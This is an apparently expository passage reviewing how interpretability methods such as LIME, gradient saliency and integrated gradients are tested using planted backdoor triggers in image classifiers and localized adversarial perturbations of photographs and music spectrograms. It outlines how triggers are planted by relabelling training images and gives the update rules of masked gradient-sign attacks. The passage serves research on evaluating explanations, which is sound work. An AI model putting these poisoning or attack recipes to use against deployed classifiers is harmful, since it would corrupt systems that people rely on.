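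Their remedy is to use an optimiser at every training step to find the worst alternative trigger, meaning one that is effective and very different from the original. The network is then trained to ignore it while still responding to the original trigger and classifying clean images correctly. This should suppress alternatives elsewhere in the image. It is less clear whether it also makes the network use the entire square, since a fragment of the square isn't very different from the whole.

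### Following a trend instead of an outline

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, assume only that the network has learned at least some of the trigger. They test whether a map's coverage of the trigger rises and falls with the trigger's effect, not how much of the trigger the map covers.

One test uses copies of a network saved while it is learning the trigger. For each copy, the test measures the probability of the target class on a stamped image and the share of the trigger that lies within the 10% of pixels the explainer ranks highest. It then calculates the Pearson correlation between the two series, which is 1 if one rises linearly with the other. Another test keeps the network fixed and stamps a growing part of the trigger, from 10% to 100%. A third test uses no trigger and checks whether the explanations stabilize as training does.

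Gradient saliency shows why one trend isn't enough to judge a method. In an example of the first test, its coverage correlated at 0.979 with the target class's probability, compared with 0.607 for LIME. In an example of the second, its correlation was −0.880, compared with 0.948 for integrated gradients. Gradient saliency may have failed there because the class score levels off once enough of the trigger is present, so the gradient shrinks just when the trigger has its full effect.

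Occlusion and a noise-averaged, squared version of integrated gradients had the highest average scores over the three CIFAR-10 tests, both 0.71, followed by ordinary integrated gradients at 0.62. LIME and Kernel SHAP did worst on Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset. LIME improved with more segments and samples, up to about 70 segments and 500 samples, so its poor result partly reflects its settings.

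The correlation between the target class's probability and an explainer's coverage of the trigger doesn't depend on the scale of the coverage. Suppose the probability is 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 at three stages. An explainer that covers 20%, 60% and 100% of the trigger has a correlation of 1, and so does one that covers 2%, 6% and 10%. The second explainer's perfect score is justified if the network learned only a tenth of the trigger, but if the network uses the whole trigger, the explainer gets the same score while missing nine tenths of the cause.

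Partial learning of a trigger matters less for explanations that identify training images instead of pixels. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes a test with a 3-by-3-pixel trigger on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. A good method should trace the prediction for a test image with the trigger back to the training images that contain it, whichever part of the trigger the network learned. The paper's own method, InfoLoss, retrieved these training images almost perfectly.

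### Helping people find an unknown trigger

All these tests give the explainer an image that contains the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown fault may not have. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether tools can help people in that position. They planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier:

| Kind of trigger | Example | How often it worked |
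| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | A smiley makes any image a bullfrog | 92% to 98% |
| Style | A jaguar-fur texture makes any image a vizsla, a breed of dog | 82% to 100% |
| Natural object | A fork makes any image a cicada | 31% to 43% |

The natural-object triggers only required relabelling photographs that already contained the object. Half of the patch and style triggers worked on a single class. For instance, a strawberry patch made the model label a red wolf as a goose but had no planted effect on other animals.

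Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained the patch, which a real investigator would not have. They measured how well each method's maps correlated with the patch's outline on 100 images and compared the result with that of a simple edge detector. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Gradient saliency, LIME and three others were slightly better than the edge detector on average, and the rest were not. The outline is an incomplete answer for the strawberry trigger, which works only on a red wolf, so a correct map should highlight some of the wolf too.

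The main experiment used feature synthesis tools, which generate pictures from scratch that push the network towards a chosen class, so they need no images of the fault. If a fork in an image makes the network classify it as "cicada", a picture optimised for "cicada" may look like a fork. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two new ones. For each trigger, participants saw ten pictures from a tool and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A different group of 100 people judged each tool, and another group saw the pictures from all nine tools.

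On average, people gave the right answer no more than half the time with any single tool. Three of the best tools used adversarial patches, small pictures optimised to change the network's classification when pasted into a photograph. One of these, SNAFUE, replaces the artificial patches with natural photographs that produce similar activations in the network. Tests with SNAFUE on a separate network without planted triggers showed that adding a cat could make the network classify an envelope as a carton. None of the tools helped people recognise the style triggers. People did best when shown the pictures from all the tools together, but the difference was not statistically significant.

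These scores probably overstate how well the tools work. Each tool was aimed at the affected class and participants had a list of eight candidates, whereas an investigator would have 1,000 classes to check and no such list. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, which may make the triggers easier to find than ordinary faults. However, a failure may be due to the participant as much as the tool, since a texture such as jaguar fur is hard to recognise in a distorted picture.

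*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that came closer to a real search, because the network also contained four secret triggers that entrants could identify by any means. The triggers were all natural objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four, and one of those two also beat the earlier record of 49% on the multiple-choice questions.

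The other successful entry, TextCAVs, is a version of TCAV that represents a concept by its name instead of a set of example images. A language model can supply a long list of names, so TextCAVs depends much less than TCAV on what the user thinks to test. The entry then searched for concepts that affected the altered network but not a normal ImageNet classifier. The entry that set the record also compared the altered network with a normal one. An investigator with only the altered network would have to narrow down the list by judgement.

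## Perturbing one region of an image

Adversarial perturbations need no special training, unlike triggers, which work only on a network that learned them from altered images. They can therefore test explainers on a network as its developers released it. In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) made an early attempt to use them as ground truth. They altered one region of a photograph until Inception v3, a standard image classifier, gave a wrong answer, and then checked whether explainers pointed to that region.

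### Confining the attack to a segment

The attack takes many small steps towards a chosen wrong label $y$. Let $J(x,y)$ be a loss that measures how far the network is from answering $y$ for the image $x$. At each step, the value $x_i$ of pixel $i$ changes as follows:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \epsilon \, M_i \, \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial J(x,y)}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The step size is $\epsilon$, and the mask $M_i$ is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside it. In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019) describe a more general version in which $M_i$ can take any value between 0 and 1, so the attack can be stronger in some places than in others.

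Suppose the step size is 0.004 and three pixels all have the value 0.500. Two are inside the region. The one with a derivative of 0.9 drops to 0.496, and the one with a derivative of −0.001 rises to 0.504. The third pixel has a derivative of 5 but stays at 0.500 because it is outside the region. The attack therefore changes pixels that hardly matter by as much as pixels that matter a great deal, and the mask alone determines which pixels can change.

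Göpfert and colleagues used 112 crops of their own photographs, which could not have been in the network's training data. They used a segmentation algorithm to divide each crop into regions by colour, regardless of what the regions showed. They then attacked up to ten of the largest regions, one at a time, always with "wolf spider" as the target label. In one example, an attack confined to a single blossom changed the network's classification from "flower" to "wolf spider". The difference between the original and the attacked picture looks like random noise.

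They discarded attacks that failed or stopped making progress, which left 608 successful ones. Most photographs therefore had to appear several times, with a different region attacked each time, so an explainer could not succeed just by highlighting the main object.

### Scoring the recovered region

The test compared gradient saliency, guided backpropagation and LIME. LIME ranks segments, while the other two score single pixels, so Göpfert and colleagues matched the size of the other explanations to LIME's. They took LIME's top segment, then its top two, and so on up to 20. If LIME's top segment had 3,000 pixels, they compared it with the 3,000 highest-scoring pixels from each of the other methods. Twenty sizes for each of 608 attacks gives 12,160 explanations per method. These are far from independent, since each explanation contains all the smaller ones for the same image.

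One score is the Jaccard index, another name for intersection over union. For a set of highlighted pixels $P$ and an attacked region $C$,

$$J(P,C) = \frac{|P \cap C|}{|P \cup C|}$$

The other is a likeness based on the Hamming distance, which counts the pixels that belong to one set but not the other. In an image with $N$ pixels,

$$H(P,C) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Ham}(P,C)}{N}$$

Both scores are 1 for a perfect match. Take an image of 6 by 6 pixels with an attacked region of 2 by 3:

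| Highlighted pixels | Shared with the region | Jaccard index | Hamming-based likeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 4 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 1 − 6/36 = 0.83 |
| 8 | 1 | 1/13 = 0.08 | 1 − 12/36 = 0.67 |
| All 36 | 6 | 6/36 = 0.17 | 1 − 30/36 = 0.17 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 − 6/36 = 0.83 |

In the first row, the explanation misses two pixels of the region and marks four outside it, so the Hamming distance is 6. A blank map scores the same because it correctly leaves all 30 pixels outside the region unmarked. The Jaccard index does not count correctly unmarked pixels, so it is more informative for a small region.

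Göpfert and colleagues ranked the three explainers for every explanation, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), and averaged the ranks:

| Explainer | Mean rank, Jaccard | Mean rank, Hamming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.06 | 2.03 |
| Gradient saliency | 2.58 | 2.59 |

The second column adds little independent support to the first. When all the explanations have the same number of pixels, both scores depend only on how many of those pixels are in the region, so they must rank the explainers the same way. The small differences suggest that the explanations were not always the same size.

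Leaving ties aside, a mean rank of 1.36 implies that LIME came first in 64% to 82% of the comparisons. The rank doesn't measure how much of the region LIME found, because a Jaccard index of 0.05 beats one of 0.04. Göpfert and colleagues plot the actual scores for one attacked photograph, where choosing pixels at random gave a very low index, but they report no averages. Three quarters of the explanations also contain more than five segments, the number LIME's users usually look at. An explanation larger than the attacked region can't reach a Jaccard index of 1, even if it covers the whole region.

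LIME's lead surprised Göpfert and colleagues because gradient saliency uses essentially the same information as the attack. They suggest that explainers do better when they focus on semantics rather than just gradients.

A simpler explanation is that the gradient doesn't show where the attack took place. Consider a linear network whose score for "wolf spider" is $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Its gradient consists of the weights $w_i$, which are the same for every image. If someone attacked ten different regions of one photograph, one at a time, the gradient map would be identical each time and could not match all ten. It would still correctly give the score's sensitivity to each pixel. Inception v3 is not linear, so its gradients do change with the image, but the largest ones need not be inside the attacked region.

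### Does the attacked region explain the prediction?

The case for using the attacked region as ground truth has four steps:

1. The attacked image differs from the original only inside the chosen region.
2. The network gives the original image one label and the attacked image another, "wolf spider".
3. The change inside the region therefore caused the change of label.
4. The region therefore explains why the network answers "wolf spider", and a correct explanation should highlight it.

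The experimenter can check the first two steps directly. The third follows from them because a trained network always gives the same output for the same input. Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, use the same reasoning when they say the perturbation reveals exactly what caused the wrong prediction.

The fourth step does not follow, because the cause of a change in a prediction can differ from the explanation of the prediction itself. An explainer receives only the attacked image, so it has to account for everything that makes the network predict "wolf spider", including evidence that was in the photograph before the attack.

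Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each label from inside and outside the region, and the attack affects only the score for "wolf spider":

| Score | From inside the region | From outside the region | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flower, before and after | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Wolf spider, before | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Wolf spider, after | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The attack raises the wolf spider's score from 4 to 6, enough to exceed the flower's. The whole increase comes from inside the region, but half of the final score comes from outside. An explainer that divides its attribution equally between inside and outside explains the prediction correctly, yet the test counts every highlighted pixel outside the region as an error.

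Göpfert and colleagues concede this point. They say it is expected that all three explainers highlighted pixels outside the attacked region, because the network uses the entire image. The attack only replaces one label with another, and pixels elsewhere can still contribute to both. They hope that a better understanding of how labels relate to each other will make it possible to choose attacks in which the outside pixels matter less.

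A tester could also run the explainer on the original image, again for "wolf spider", and subtract that map from the one for the attacked image. This would remove the evidence that was already in the original image. In the table, the difference is 2 inside the region and 0 outside. This comparison would test whether an explainer can account for the change the attack caused, which is all the first three steps establish. It would not suit every method, since a gradient, for example, measures sensitivity and does not divide up a score.

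The region can be too large as well as too small. Praher and colleagues warn that nobody knows which parts of a perturbation led to the wrong answer, and that the most heavily altered parts may not be the most influential. The sign in the update rule makes an overly large region likely, because it alters every pixel in the region whose derivative isn't zero. Some of those changes may be unnecessary, so a correct map could lose points for leaving those pixels out, as with a partly learned trigger.

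The test still has some value despite the concession about outside pixels. A map that completely avoids the attacked region is hard to defend, since the label would not have changed without the perturbation. But the test can't show that an explainer with a Jaccard index of 0.5 is more faithful than one with 0.3, because the correct explanation might score 0.3.

### Compact regions and compact explanations

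Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022) object in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* that the comparison may be unfair to gradient methods. These methods often spread attribution over the whole image, although it may still be concentrated around the relevant area. LIME returns whole segments, and the attacks were also confined to whole segments.

Suppose the attacked region covers 100 of an image's 1,000 pixels. LIME selects one segment of 100 pixels, 70 of them in the region, so its Jaccard index is 70/130, or 0.54. A gradient map's 100 highest pixels include 40 in the region and 60 scattered elsewhere, so its index is only 40/160, or 0.25. Yet the map highlights 40% of the region's pixels but under 7% of the others, and a person looking at it would see at once where the attack was. Hoedt and colleagues later addressed this problem by averaging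 each method's attributions over segments.

Göpfert and colleagues point out that a perfect score is almost impossible for LIME because its default segmentation algorithm differs from the one they used to choose the attacked regions. This puts LIME at a disadvantage only compared with a test that uses the same algorithm for both steps. Both algorithms group neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so a red blossom on green leaves is likely to form a segment under either. The choice of algorithm still affects LIME's results, as it did on the hand-built network that counts colours. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, tried four segmentation algorithms on biological images and found that the areas LIME marked as relevant varied strongly between them.

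The way LIME switches segments off may also have helped it. By default, LIME fills a segment with its average colour (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). In an evenly coloured blossom, this barely changes the picture but erases the fine noise that the attack added. LIME then comes close to testing directly whether the noise in that segment was needed for the answer "wolf spider".

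The same default can also make LIME miss evidence outside the attacked region. Garreau and Mardaoui's analysis implies that a segment whose average colour closely resembles the original can get a coefficient near zero, even if it is important to the prediction. A plain patch of sand that made the network more likely to predict "wolf spider" might therefore go unmarked. This omission would be an error, but it would raise LIME's score in a test that treats everything outside the attacked region as irrelevant.

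Garreau and Mardaoui also found that, for sufficiently smooth models, LIME's results resemble integrated gradients summed over the same segments. This makes it doubtful that LIME performed best because it focuses on semantics. A gradient-based method might do about as well if it also reported its results by segment, although Göpfert and colleagues did not test integrated gradients.

LIME doesn't always perform best when the target is compact, however. In *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?*, Lin, Shafiee and colleagues (2019) pasted adversarial patches onto 410 ImageNet photographs and measured how well four explainers located the patches that changed a ResNet-50's prediction. Depending on patch size, LIME's intersection over union was between 0.4% and 1.5%. SHAP reached 2.9% to 3.5%, and Expected Gradients, which combines ideas from SHAP and integrated gradients, reached 1.8% to 2.6%. GSInquire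 scored highest, with 13.9% to 20.0%.

GSInquire builds on earlier work by two of the paper's authors, so its lead needs independent confirmation. LIME's result is also strangely low. The largest patches cover a substantial part of the photograph, and even randomly chosen pixels should overlap with them by more than 0.4% unless the explanation is tiny. LIME may score low because a patch covering several of its segments can still work when LIME switches off any one of them.

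### The attacks that failed

Failed attacks have to be discarded, because an attack that leaves the label unchanged provides no ground truth. But the 608 successful attacks are probably not a random sample of all the attempts, of which there were at most 1,120 (112 photographs with up to ten regions each).

Small regions are harder to attack. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) measured this on Inception v3 with 50 images. It used an iterative gradient-sign attack that limits how much each pixel can change, and confined the attack to smaller and smaller areas in the centre of the image. The attack succeeded on every image when it could change at least three quarters of the pixels, on 84% when it could change half, and on 36% when it could change a quarter. With a quarter, it also needed about 24 times as many steps as on the full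 image, while another attack, which doesn't use the sign of the gradient, still succeeded on 72% of images. The size of the effect therefore depends on the method.

The 608 attacks therefore probably include too many large regions, which are easier to find. If an explainer picks as many pixels at random as the region contains, the expected Jaccard index is about 0.03 for a region covering 5% of the image and about 0.14 for one covering 25%. This raises the scores of all three explainers, so it matters less for their ranking than for the claim that they detect a substantial part of the attacked region. The ranking could still change if LIME's advantage depends on the size of the region.

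The success of an attack also depends on which part of the image is changed. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted a ready-made adversarial patch covering about 5% of the image onto photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The patch changed the predicted label for 39% of the photographs when placed at random and 46% when a segmentation network placed it over the main object. This difference may be partly because the patch hides the object, which faint noise does not do. But if noise also works better on objects, the successful attacks will include too few background regions.

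An explainer that outlined the main object in every photograph, whatever the network did, would then score better than it deserved. Guided backpropagation may do this, since its maps hardly changed between the object and scene networks in Yang and Kim's benchmark. Göpfert and colleagues attacked several regions of the same photograph, so a tester could also use their images to detect this fault, by checking whether the explainer gives each region more attribution when that region is attacked.

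## Perturbing whole recordings and photographs

Göpfert and colleagues confined each attack to one region of a photograph, which may have favoured explainers that highlight compact regions. Praher and colleagues let the perturbation spread over the entire input. They then checked whether the perturbation in the parts that an explainer ranked highest was enough on its own to change the prediction.

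Praher and colleagues use a network that classifies music excerpts of about 1.6 seconds as "sing" or "no sing". Its input is a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other, in which each cell records how loud one frequency is at one moment. They trained the network on 61 songs and tested it on another 16, where it was wrong about 11.5% of the time.

The explainer, LIME, divides the spectrogram into 20 rectangular segments in a grid of five time steps by four frequency bands. It switches a segment off by filling it with the spectrogram's mean value, and tests 8,192 altered copies of each excerpt.

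### Shapes drawn on a spectrogram

Drawing on the spectrogram easily fooled an earlier version of this network. Praher and colleagues drew on the spectrograms of excerpts that their network had classified as "no sing". They adjusted each drawing until the output changed to "sing", then ran LIME. In their published examples, LIME's three top-ranked rectangles lie on the drawing, and its linear model fits the network's outputs fairly well.

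They point out that a researcher could stop here and trust LIME because it highlights what a person would expect. They give no success rate for the drawings, so we don't know how often LIME finds one.

### The label-flip rate

For the main experiments, Praher and colleagues computed perturbations that a listener should not notice. The attack looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes this sum small:

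$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \alpha\,L(f(x+\delta),\,t)$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the target $t$, which is always the opposite of the original prediction. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the attack's success and less to keeping the perturbation small. One version of the attack alters the spectrogram directly. The other alters the recorded waveform, and the perturbation is then the difference between the new and original spectrograms.

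They cut the perturbation into 20 pieces along the borders of LIME's rectangles. LIME explains the prediction for the fully attacked excerpt, and they add only the pieces in its top $k$ rectangles to the clean excerpt. The label-flip rate is the share of excerpts whose prediction changes:

$$\mathrm{LFR}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\,c(x_n + M_n\odot\delta_n)\neq c(x_n)\,\right]$$

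Here $c$ is the predicted label, and the mask $M_n$ is 1 inside the chosen rectangles and 0 elsewhere.

The network outputs "sing" if its score exceeds 0.51. Suppose a clean excerpt scores 0.40 and the full perturbation raises the score to 0.60. The excerpt counts as a flip if LIME's three pieces raise the score to 0.53, but not if they raise it to 0.49, even though they would then account for almost half of the full increase.

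Earlier work on singing detection had shown users three segments, so Praher and colleagues started with $k = 3$:

| Change of prediction | Attack on the waveform | Attack on the spectrogram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "No sing" to "sing" | 53% | 41% |
| "Sing" to "no sing" | 21% | 32% |

The full perturbation flips every one of these excerpts, so in most cases the three pieces that LIME picked were not enough.

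### Picking segments by size

A low rate could mean that LIME picked the wrong pieces or that no three pieces could flip the prediction. Praher and colleagues therefore added a baseline that picks the $k$ pieces with the largest squared length $\|\delta\|_2^2$. For almost every $k$ from 1 to 20, this baseline flipped more predictions than LIME. LIME needed nearly all 20 pieces to get close to 100%.

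We can estimate the gap at three pieces from counts in the extended study by Hoedt and colleagues, which appeared online in *Neural Computing and Applications* in October 2022. They report that the largest piece alone flipped 52 excerpts, the largest three flipped 146, and the largest five flipped 215. The design allows for up to 320 excerpts (20 from each of 16 songs). If all of them were available, the baseline's rates were 16%, 46% and 67%. LIME's rate for three pieces on the same attack averages between 36% and 37%, so on that assumption it trailed the baseline by about 9 percentage points.

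In another comparison, Praher and colleagues removed the limit on $k$. They added every piece with a positive LIME weight (evidence for the new label), and then the same number of pieces chosen by size.

| Change of prediction | Attack on | LIME's positive pieces | Same number, by size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No sing" to "sing" | Waveform | 86% | 99% |
| "No sing" to "sing" | Spectrogram | 91% | 98% |
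| "Sing" to "no sing" | Waveform | 49% | 74% |
| "Sing" to "no sing" | Spectrogram | 44% | 55% |

Both selection methods do much worse in the lower two rows. Hiding a voice apparently takes more of the perturbation than imitating one, perhaps because the network can still detect the voice in any rectangle left clean. So LIME's poor result on sung excerpts is partly due to the attack.

The baseline compares the attacked excerpt with the clean one, while LIME only gets the attacked one, so the baseline is not an alternative explainer. Praher and colleagues acknowledge that a user would not know the size of a perturbation. The baseline's success proves only that LIME could have chosen better pieces.

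### One altered segment

A perturbation spread over the whole spectrogram may give LIME too many candidates, so Praher and colleagues kept only the excerpts whose prediction flips when the single largest piece of the perturbation is added. Each attacked excerpt then differs from the clean one in only one rectangle, which matches one of LIME's segments exactly. LIME ranked that segment first in fewer than half of the cases. When they repeated the test with the three and five largest pieces, LIME rarely found all of them.

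A random choice among 20 rectangles would be right 5% of the time. With three altered rectangles, a random choice of three would include all of them once in 1,140 attempts and none of them about 60% of the time. Finding every altered rectangle is therefore a harsh standard, and LIME could fall well short of it and still be informative.

Praher and colleagues also used the one-segment test to check whether LIME's own measure of quality, the fidelity score, could be used to spot wrong explanations. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that LIME's linear model reproduces, with 1 as a perfect fit. Explanations that missed the altered rectangle scored slightly lower on average than those that found it, but the two ranges overlapped so much that a user could not tell from the score whether an explanation was right.

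This is less surprising given that a high score means the linear model predicts well the effect of replacing rectangles with the mean value. The calculation doesn't use the clean excerpt, so the score has no direct connection with what the attack changed.

### Five image classifiers and thirteen explainers

Hoedt and colleagues extended the experiments to photographs. They attacked five ImageNet classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-50, DenseNet161 and Inception v3), aiming each attack at a randomly chosen wrong class. They tested 13 explainers on a tenth of the 50,000 validation images: LIME, gradient saliency, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, and nine combinations of the last three with SmoothGrad or its squared and variance variants.

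To compare LIME fairly with the explainers that score pixels, Hoedt and colleagues averaged each pixel map over LIME's segments, so that every explainer gives one score per segment. They tried averaging the raw scores, the absolute values, and the positive scores only. The choice can change which segment ranks higher. Suppose the pixels of segment A have scores of 0.6, −0.5, 0.4 and −0.5, and those of segment B all have 0.2. Segment B ranks higher by the raw average (0.2 against 0), but A ranks higher by the average of absolute values (0.5 against 0.2).

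They chose absolute values because these gave the highest label-flip rates in preliminary tests. If anything, this choice helps the pixel methods, so it can't explain why LIME outperformed them.

Hoedt and colleagues divided the photographs into segments in two ways, with a grid of 16 squares and with SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The table gives the label-flip rates for three segments, in per cent. IG stands for integrated gradients and GBP for guided backpropagation.

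| Network | LIME, image-based | IG, image-based | Gradient, image-based | GBP, image-based | LIME, squares | IG, squares | Gradient, squares | GBP, squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 68.5 | 52.2 | 57.8 | 60.2 | 41.1 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.8 |
| VGG16 | 55.4 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 49.4 | 28.1 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 31.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 44.7 | 27.2 | 27.1 | 36.2 | 17.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
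| DenseNet161 | 37.8 | 22.4 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 13.9 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 9.3 |
| Inception v3 | 40.9 | 28.1 | 26.5 | 27.9 | 15.1 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 13.0 |

With image-based segments, LIME led on every network. With squares, the four methods performed similarly, and guided backpropagation was slightly ahead on three networks.

The comparison with the size baseline had a different result than in audio. Hoedt and colleagues tested increasing shares of the segments and found that every standard explainer did at least as well as the baseline. All four did slightly better on AlexNet and Inception v3, but only LIME did on DenseNet161.

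They also repeated the test with one, three or five altered segments. When only one was altered, the explainers missed it in most photographs. With three or five altered, the explainers tended to find between one and three. Picking five at random would find an average of 1.6 of the five altered squares. In a photograph with 11 segments, it would find an average of 2.3 of the five altered ones, so finding two of the five is not evidence that an explainer works.

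Hoedt and colleagues conclude that explainers do somewhat better on simpler networks, with AlexNet the easiest. But their attack could change each pixel by up to 0.10 on AlexNet and only 0.05 on the other four networks. Three segments of a stronger perturbation should flip more labels, whichever explainer picks them.

They also conclude that the standard gradient methods usually beat their smoothed versions. In the label-flip rates for image-based segments, the smoothed version was better in 22 of 45 comparisons. Smoothing made guided backpropagation worse on all five networks, but it improved integrated gradients (from 27% to 33% on ResNet-50, for example) and the plain gradient on the three most accurate networks. The tests with one, three or five altered segments support the conclusion better, because the standard methods were usually slightly ahead in them.

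### Eleven segments or sixteen squares

For LIME on ResNet-50, the label-flip rate was 44.7% with image-based segments and 17.5% with squares. Hoedt and colleagues describe explanations as more meaningful with image-based segments when $k = 3$, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because more of the perturbation went into the photograph with image-based segments. They asked SLIC for 16 segments and it produced about 11 per photograph, so three segments made up 27% of the segments on average, while three squares made up 19%.

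Their follow-up addresses part of this by adding equal percentages of the segments. On all five networks, LIME still did better with image-based segments, and the other explainers did better with squares. The advantage of image-based segments is therefore specific to LIME, and the higher rates for the gradient methods in the left half of the table probably come from the larger share.

Equal percentages still don't guarantee equal areas, because image-based segments vary in size. This may also help explain LIME's lead. LIME measures the effect of removing a whole segment, so big segments tend to get big coefficients. Averaging a pixel map over each segment removes that tendency by dividing by the area. Perturbing a big segment also changes more of the image, so an explainer that favours big segments will flip more labels even if it fails to locate the important evidence.

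LIME's lead nearly vanishes when the segments are squares, which all have the same area. On Inception v3, LIME was 13 percentage points ahead of integrated gradients with image-based segments and 0.1 points ahead with squares. Another possible reason is that greying out a whole object is more informative than greying out a square that cuts through it. Adding up the pixel scores in each segment instead of averaging them would help separate the two explanations, and it would take almost no extra work.

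### Why size is a better guide in audio

The baseline's strength in audio and weakness in images may come from the attacks and not from the explainers. The audio attack penalises the squared length of the perturbation. For a single cell $i$ of the spectrogram, the penalty and the loss balance when

$$2\delta_i + \alpha\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_i} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |\delta_i| = \frac{\alpha}{2}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_i}\right|$$

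The spectrogram attack uses $\alpha = 15$. With this value, a cell where the loss has a slope of 0.004 settles at a change of 0.03, and one with a slope of 0.0004 settles at 0.003. The perturbation stays large only where it helps the attack. The real attack follows this rule only approximately because it takes fixed-size steps and cuts off large changes.

The image attack has no such penalty. Like the attack on single regions, it moves every pixel by the same step (here 0.01), however much the pixel matters. A pixel that moves in one direction reaches the limit of 0.05 on the total change after five steps. If all pixels changed equally, the 16 squares would tie and the baseline would choose among them at random. Among image-based segments, it would choose the largest.

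Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) provide evidence for this difference in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*. They divided images into an 8-by-8 grid and used Shapley values to measure how much each region reduced the size of the perturbation that an attack needs. The important regions were also the heavily altered ones when the attack limited the perturbation's squared length, but usually not when it limited only the largest change to any pixel. On one portrait, an attack of the second kind spread its changes evenly over the picture, although the important regions were mostly on the face.

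The important regions were similar for both kinds of attack, with an overlap of 0.68 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 is identical. The sizes of the changes were less similar, at 0.47 to 0.67. These figures come from only ten images per setting, and Wang and colleagues judged from pictures how well the size of the changes matched the importance of the regions.

If the same holds for the networks here, we can't conclude that explainers work better on photographs than on music. The audio baseline that LIME had to beat was close to a direct measurement of what the attack needed, while the image baseline contained very little information about it. Running the penalised attack on the photographs would show how much of the difference in results is due to the attack.

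### What a flip establishes

A flip proves that part of a perturbation is enough to change the label of that input. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives exact definitions that help to say what this leaves open. Let $f_S(x)$ be the model's average output when it keeps the features in $S$ and the experimenter replaces all the others with reference values. Let $S^c$ be the features outside $S$, and $f_\varnothing$ the average output when every feature has been replaced. Then $S$ is sufficient if keeping it preserves the output, and necessary if removing it brings the output back to the reference level:

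$$|f(x) - f_S(x)| \le \epsilon \quad\text{(sufficient)}, \qquad |f_{S^c}(x) - f_\varnothing(x)| \le \epsilon \quad\text{(necessary)}$$

A sufficient set need not be necessary, because the rest of the input can contain important features too.

The label-flip test is a test of sufficiency in which the clean input supplies the reference values and only the label has to be preserved. If any one of three perturbed rectangles would turn "no sing" into "sing", an explainer that picks just one gets a full score, even though it leaves out two that could equally cause the change. Neither paper reports a test of necessity, which would start from the fully attacked excerpt and restore the clean sound in LIME's rectangles, much as the trigger experiments restored clean pixels.

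A flip proves somewhat less in photographs, because any new label counts. Suppose an attack changes a photograph's label from "beagle" to "teapot", and three pieces of the attack change it to "basset hound". The explainer was explaining "teapot", but it gets credit for pieces that only weakened the evidence for "beagle". This can't happen with the singing detector, because it has only two classes.

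### What a failed flip leaves open

Failed flips are harder to interpret, and the case against the explainers depends on them. A flip may fail because the attack barely succeeded. If the full perturbation raises the singing score from 0.40 to 0.52 and the threshold is 0.51, the chosen pieces must produce 92% of the increase. Even an explainer that ranked all 20 pieces perfectly would fail with $k = 3$ if the increase were spread across many pieces. The result therefore depends on how far past the threshold the attack went, which neither paper reports.

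The pieces may also depend on each other, because the attack optimised the perturbation as a whole. Wang and colleagues found that a group of perturbed pixels can contribute more than its members do separately, and that these groups did not follow objects or other visible parts of the picture. A cut along the edge of a square can therefore separate pixels that only work together.

Both problems make the highest possible rate uncertain, but an experimenter could measure it by trying every choice of three pieces. There are 1,140 ways to choose three rectangles out of 20, so this would take fewer runs of the network than the 8,192 that LIME used for each excerpt. For photographs, there are 560 choices with 16 squares and 165 with 11 segments, compared with the 512 runs LIME used there. If the best three pieces flipped 50% of the labels, 45% would be an excellent result. The size baseline gives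 only a lower limit for this maximum, and probably a poor one for images.

*I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (2026) reports that, for some audio classifiers, altering a single frequency is often enough to change the classification. However, that method searches for a frequency that works, while the label-flip test can only use parts of a fixed perturbation.

LIME can also fail because it measures a different effect from the label-flip test. LIME replaces a rectangle of the attacked excerpt with the mean value, which removes both the perturbation and the music underneath, while the label-flip test adds the perturbation to clean music. In the example below, the singing score is the sum of the contributions from two rectangles and a constant 0.05 from the rest of the excerpt.

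| Rectangle | Filled with the mean | Clean | Attacked | Effect measured by LIME | Effect of the perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

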